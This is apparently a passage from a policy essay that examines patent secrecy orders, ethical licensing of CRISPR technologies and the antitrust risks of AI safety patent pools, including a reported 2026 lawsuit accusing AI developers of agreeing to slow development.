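The government lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions, and two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. The mass release allowed Gross to compare inventions kept secret for years with similar ones kept secret for only months.

Companies that had received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and for those without government research contracts. The orders also seem to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, a chemical company, for technical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant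 difference between the two groups.

Secrecy also held back later inventors. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for much longer, after adjusting for differences between fields and years. The gap came mainly from inventions that others would have made in the first few years, so Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

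The orders seem to have kept information from the public, though the government's other wartime security rules may also have helped. Other patents and books used new terms from secret patents no more than other new terms until 1945, when use of the secret patents' terms suddenly rose. This does not show what foreign governments knew. Soviet spies obtained atomic secrets from people inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and Gross excluded the project's patents from the analysis.

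### Laboratories that file few patents

A secrecy order can apply only to an invention in a patent application. Anthropic and OpenAI file few applications, so the officials who screen for dangerous inventions never see most of their methods. Google files hundreds a year, so the officials see more of its methods. The table compares a developer's options for handling a dangerous training method.

| What the developer does | Who can read about the method? | Can the developer stop others from using it independently? |
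|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret | Outsiders only if it leaks | No |
| Publishes a paper | Everyone, immediately | No |
| Applies for patents in several countries | Everyone, normally after 18 months | Yes, where and when a country grants the patent |
| Applies only in the United States and opts out of early publication | Everyone, once the office grants the patent | Yes, in the United States after the grant |
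| Applies and receives a secrecy order | Only people with permission | Not while the order lasts |

Gross notes that companies under a secrecy order could still use their inventions internally. An AI company could therefore, in principle, keep training models with a secret method on its own servers. The order would keep the method from competitors but would not make the company's own models any safer.

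A secrecy order can also come too late, after the invention has been published. American law gives inventors a one-year grace period to apply for a patent after publishing, so a laboratory can post a paper in January and apply in June. Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 made such early publication more attractive. Nestor considers removing the grace period for inventions that might receive an order, but thinks this would be fair only if the government told inventors which technologies it was worried about.

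Using secrecy orders widely against AI could also make them less effective. Officials who discussed a peacetime programme in 1945 feared that it would lead inventors to hide their work. If Google expected the government to block its most valuable AI patents, it could stop applying for them and keep the methods secret. The government would then learn less about dangerous research than it does now.

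A large AI company could also challenge a secrecy order in court. Nestor argues that some orders on private inventors may violate the constitutional right to free speech, because they forbid publishing information that did not come from the government. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and said there is "a heavy presumption" against such bans. A court might still uphold an order on a method that clearly helped people make weapons. Few inventors have made the free speech argument in court, partly because they must first get past procedural barriers that protect the government from lawsuits.

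The government can regulate AI companies more directly outside patent law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished Trump administration framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models, though it was unclear in October which models it covered. A limit on releasing weights would also apply whether or not the developer had applied for any patents.

Congress could also require laboratories to report dangerous methods confidentially, as the Atomic Energy Act does for some nuclear inventions. Unlike secrecy orders, this would cover trade secrets. But officials would have to define a dangerous method before anyone had reported one, and the reports would put the most dangerous methods in one place, where foreign spies could steal them.

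## Whether patent holders can act as regulators

Schemes such as CAITE and a safety patent pool assume that whoever owns a technology can set rules for everyone who needs it. There is no record of anyone doing this with AI methods, but biologists have tried it with gene editing and with animals that contain human cells.

### The Broad Institute's conditions

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA, which researchers adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. A guide molecule leads an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts it, and the gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. The Broad Institute, a nonprofit research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, holds American patents on using CRISPR-Cas9 in plant and animal cells.

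In September 2016 the institute licensed these patents to the seed company Monsanto but prohibited three uses. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, gives the institute's reasons:

- Gene drives spread a gene rapidly through a wild species and could disrupt ecosystems.
- Sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year.
- Editing tobacco could increase smoking. The institute still allows it for basic research and for making other products, such as medical proteins.

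An earlier licence, to the drug developer Editas Medicine, prohibits editing human embryos, eggs or sperm (germline editing) for any purpose. It also prohibits modifying animal cells to grow organs for human transplants. The Broad Institute has since issued more than 200 non-exclusive licences, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, and still does not license germline editing.

There is no public record of the institute suing anyone or ending a licence over these conditions. The conditions may have changed little, because they mostly ruled out things that companies were not already doing. More than 30 years after the idea first appeared, nobody had sold sterile seeds. Since 2015, the US Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos.

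The conditions also do not cover academics, who need no written licence for research. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The Broad's licence terms did not prevent this, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Esvelt's plan for gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the other, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If a carrier and its descendants keep mating with wild animals, an ordinary edited gene will be in about one in 1,000 descendants in the tenth generation, while a perfect drive will be in all of them. A drive could wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a single escaped carrier could also change a wild species.

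Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at MIT, worked out a CRISPR gene drive in 2014, and Harvard applied for a patent on it. A few months later a laboratory in California had the same idea independently and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safeguards. MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) describes how Esvelt wanted to respond by using patents to make university scientists disclose their plans before starting experiments and follow safety procedures that he and others had agreed on in 2015. Scientists who refused would have to work on something else. He compared the plan to copyleft.

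Jacob Sherkow, a law professor, told the magazine that patent owners can set conditions of this kind but that Esvelt might have to sue people to enforce them. Since Harvard had filed the application, Esvelt would also have needed Harvard to sue other universities. The Federal Circuit's ruling against Duke University suggests that such a suit could succeed in the United States, even though patent owners traditionally leave academics alone.

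There is no public record of any such lawsuit. In slides for the European Parliament, Esvelt (2020) was still asking for a registry where scientists would share proposals before starting experiments, which is much of what the patents were supposed to achieve. By then he presented patents mainly as a way to keep companies out. In an essay for the news site STAT, Esvelt argues that early gene-drive projects should be nonprofit because the public trusts companies less, and accepts that this will not help his own patent income.

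Scientists' behaviour may have improved without enforcement. *Taking stock*, a review of gene-drive research, finds that the research largely follows a set of published principles. But the principles are voluntary and backed by scientists and funders, so the finding is better evidence for professional agreement than for patents.

### An application that was meant to fail or to block

Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, applied in 1997 for a patent on chimeras, animals that combine human cells with those of another species. He had not made one and did not want to. His partner was Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against biotechnology, who gave a copy of the application to The Washington Post (1998). A patent would let the two men stop others from making chimeras until it expired, and a refusal would give them a precedent against patents on such creatures.

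Bruce Lehman, the head of the patent office, announced on 1 April 1998 that he would never approve the application. Dowie (2004), in *Gods and Monsters*, writes that this shocked legal scholars, because the office normally doesn't comment on pending applications. The office formally rejected the application in 1999, saying that the claims, read broadly, covered a human being (BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit*, 1999). Newman also tried a narrower claim to embryos that combined human cells with those of a non-primate (reproduced in Patently-O's *USPTO: Still No Patent on Life Containing Human Cells*, 2005).

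In February 2005 the patent office refused again, because the chimera would be too close to a human. The office's deputy commissioner admitted that nobody knew how to draw the line "in terms of crude percentages" (*Patent on hybrid human denied*, Animal People, 2005).

While the application was pending, Rifkin used it as a threat. Kamenetsky's *Chimera conflict* reports that when scientists discussed making embryos from human and mouse cells, Rifkin warned that they would be liable for infringement if the patent issued. The patent never issued, so he could not sue.

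Newman and Rifkin got the refusal they wanted, and in 2011 Congress prohibited patents on human organisms. But the blog Patent Baristas called the application a publicity stunt that settled little, since the patent office already allowed patents on animals such as mice with a human immune system. Scientists were also still free to make chimeras, and some continued to do so. Subramaniam's *EPO Board of Appeal Decides Pig/Human Chimera Patent Offends Human Dignity* describes a later European application on pigs that would grow human blood and blood vessels. The European Patent Office refused it on moral grounds.

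### Enforcement for profit

A patent owner can change what laboratories do by enforcing its rights. *Biotechnology, health and patents as private governance tools* (McMahon, 2020) gives the example of Myriad Genetics, which had patents on two human genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Mutations in these genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad sent warning letters to other American laboratories that tested for these mutations, and nine stopped. It became the country's only commercial provider and charged about $2,200 for a test. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolated genes could not be patented, competitors offered tests for $995.

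Myriad succeeded because the laboratories sold their tests openly and it stood to profit from stopping them. A patent owner with ethical motives has to pay for enforcement without that reward. McMahon is more concerned that the Broad and Myriad exercised the same legal power, and that neither needed anyone's approval.

### The case for ethical licences

*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) argues that patent licences can put a controversial use on hold while society decides how to handle it. A patent owner can act without waiting for many groups to agree, and if it developed the technology, it may be the first to see how people could misuse it. Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines, and its terms can be narrower than a law. Because patents expire, the pause also ends automatically. Guerrini and colleagues concede that companies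 pay less for a licence with restrictions, and that owners may not want to make difficult ethical judgements. They recommend such licences as a supplement to regulation.

Sherkow, who co-wrote that article, and two colleagues later proposed an "ethical thicket" of patents against germline editing. They were concerned about parents who travel abroad to avoid a ban at home. In countries with weak medical rules but strong patent protection, patent owners could sue clinics that offered the procedure. Sherkow calls this a hurdle and not a complete solution (University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper: Use patent law to curb unethical human-genome editing*).

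Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, wants governments to make these decisions. The Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy calls for patent regulation in rapidly-advancing gene editing* (2018) summarises her proposal for "government-driven regulation using the patent system". An advisory committee, including representatives of environmental, health and commercial bodies, would help the patent office decide when to intervene. The government could allow some patents, require the owners of others to license them, and exclude some inventions from patenting, as Congress did with atomic weapons.

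*Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) objects that her committee would face the same disagreements that slow legislation, and that people would fight over who sat on it. The article instead proposes an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization. If this committee recommended against germline editing, for example, a country could refuse to enforce a CRISPR patent unless the patent's owner prohibited that use worldwide. This would put pressure on owners who need their patents, but little on an AI company with few patents, such as Anthropic.

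### The case against

The most basic objection is that nobody chose patent owners to make rules for others. *The Role of Patents and Licensing* (Matthews, Brown and colleagues, 2021) reports that an advisory committee of the World Health Organization called licence restrictions efficient but "certainly not democratic". The Broad consulted outside experts but decided on its licence conditions itself. Few people object to those conditions, but an owner with other values could use the same power to prohibit research on contraception. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021) suggests that owners could consult citizens' juries, panels of randomly chosen people who study a question before giving advice. This would make the rules more legitimate only if owners had to follow the advice.

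Scheinerman and Sherkow also warn that patent owners could quickly reverse private restrictions. An owner can leave a condition out of its next licence or sell the patent to someone who does not share its concerns. The Broad's earliest CRISPR patents will expire around the end of 2033, 20 years after it filed the full applications, even if gene drives are still dangerous.

Other owners may set different terms. How much this matters depends on whether a company needs a licence from every owner or from only one. Suppose there are n owners and each has an independent probability q of prohibiting a certain use. If a company needs all their patents, one refusal is enough, and the chance that the ban holds is

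1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If any one of the patents would do, the company can go to the most permissive owner, so the chance is only

qⁿ

With four owners and a q of 50%, the ban holds 94% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second. CRISPR in American agriculture was closer to the first case. Seed companies wanted to license patents from both the Broad and DuPont Pioneer, and the two offered a joint licence that kept the Broad's three bans (Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*). The Broad had a weaker position in Europe, where the European Patent Office revoked one of its main patents and, by 2021, a rival group around the University of California held all the first-generation CRISPR-Cas9 patents.

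Enforcement can also be selective. A patent owner can sue a competitor over a dangerous experiment and ignore the same experiment at a partner's laboratory, whereas a government agency usually has to give reasons for its decisions and can face a challenge in court if it treats similar cases differently. The Broad's ban on gene drives is uneven too, though less deliberately, because it binds companies while much of the research takes place in universities.

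### Four differences between gene editing and AI

The Broad could set conditions partly because it owned patents that many companies needed. None of the tens of thousands of AI patents is as clearly essential, and developers can often replace one method with another. Google's transformer patents come closest. To attach safety conditions to them, Google would have to start enforcing patents that competitors have long been able to ignore.

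The second difference is how much companies need a licence. A seed or drug company may spend years developing a product before it earns anything, and its investors want to know that no patent owner can block the sale. The company therefore has a strong reason to ask permission first, as Monsanto did. AI developers commonly adopt a published method within months and deal with patent claims later, if at all.

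Breaches are also easier to detect in biology than in AI. A competitor can buy an edited seed and read its DNA. A CRISPR gene drive carries the genes for its own editing machinery, so a laboratory that catches an affected insect can identify the drive. A training method leaves no such trace in a chatbot's answers. A licence could require inspections of a company's servers, but the company would have to need the licence badly enough to agree.

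Gene editing develops slowly enough for licence terms to be negotiated before products are ready. The Broad licensed its patents to Monsanto almost four years after first applying for them, and Monsanto still had to develop its crops. AI developers replace their models within months, so safety conditions negotiated for one method could be obsolete before the licence was signed.

Even a company that accepted a licence might not be able to control the danger. Monsanto can choose not to build a gene drive. The developer of a general language model can promise not to make weapons with it, but customers may try to, and the developer cannot stop them once the weights are public. A behavioural-use licence on the weights would pass the restriction on to users, but it would have the same enforcement problem.

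### When competitors refuse together

A company acting alone can usually refuse to license its important patents without breaking antitrust law. Companies that refuse jointly take a bigger risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five leading AI developers pooled their patents and refused to license a start-up that had failed the pool's safety test, the start-up could call this a group boycott, and customers could complain that they had fewer products to choose from. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

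A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had prohibited its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and it told the engineers to take their argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

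Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to delay a technology. In 1969 the American government accused the big car makers of using a patent-sharing agreement to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement to delay a technology can protect the public or save the companies money, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which.

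A pool can reduce the antitrust risk by having independent experts write the safety test, offering a licence to everyone who passes, and leaving members free to license their own patents separately. The Justice Department has accepted patent pools with similar safeguards, including one for the DVD. But those pools made a technology easier to use, while a safety pool would exist partly to keep some companies from using the technology it covers.

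On 18 September 2026 four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. According to the complaint, the companies did so largely on 12 September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The companies had not commented by 19 September.

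The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they expressed similar opinions. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2007, a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Four executives supporting the same plan on the same day is some evidence of an agreement, but much weaker evidence than a contract. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them, which will be difficult if the companies kept improving their products at the usual speed. Plaintiffs who sued a safety patent pool could prove an agreement much more easily, since the pool's members would have signed one.

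Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, asking the American government to mediate between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". His objection resembles the complaint that ethical licences have no public mandate.

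A waiver looks unlikely for now. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune. Most of the experts whose answers appeared in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Through guidance, regulators could tell companies which discussions the government will not challenge, but subscribers or competitors could still sue.

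Amodei's waiver would also cover only conversations, so a patent pool that refused licences would need a broader waiver. A company that acts alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run in November, avoids most of the antitrust risk, but its competitors can continue.
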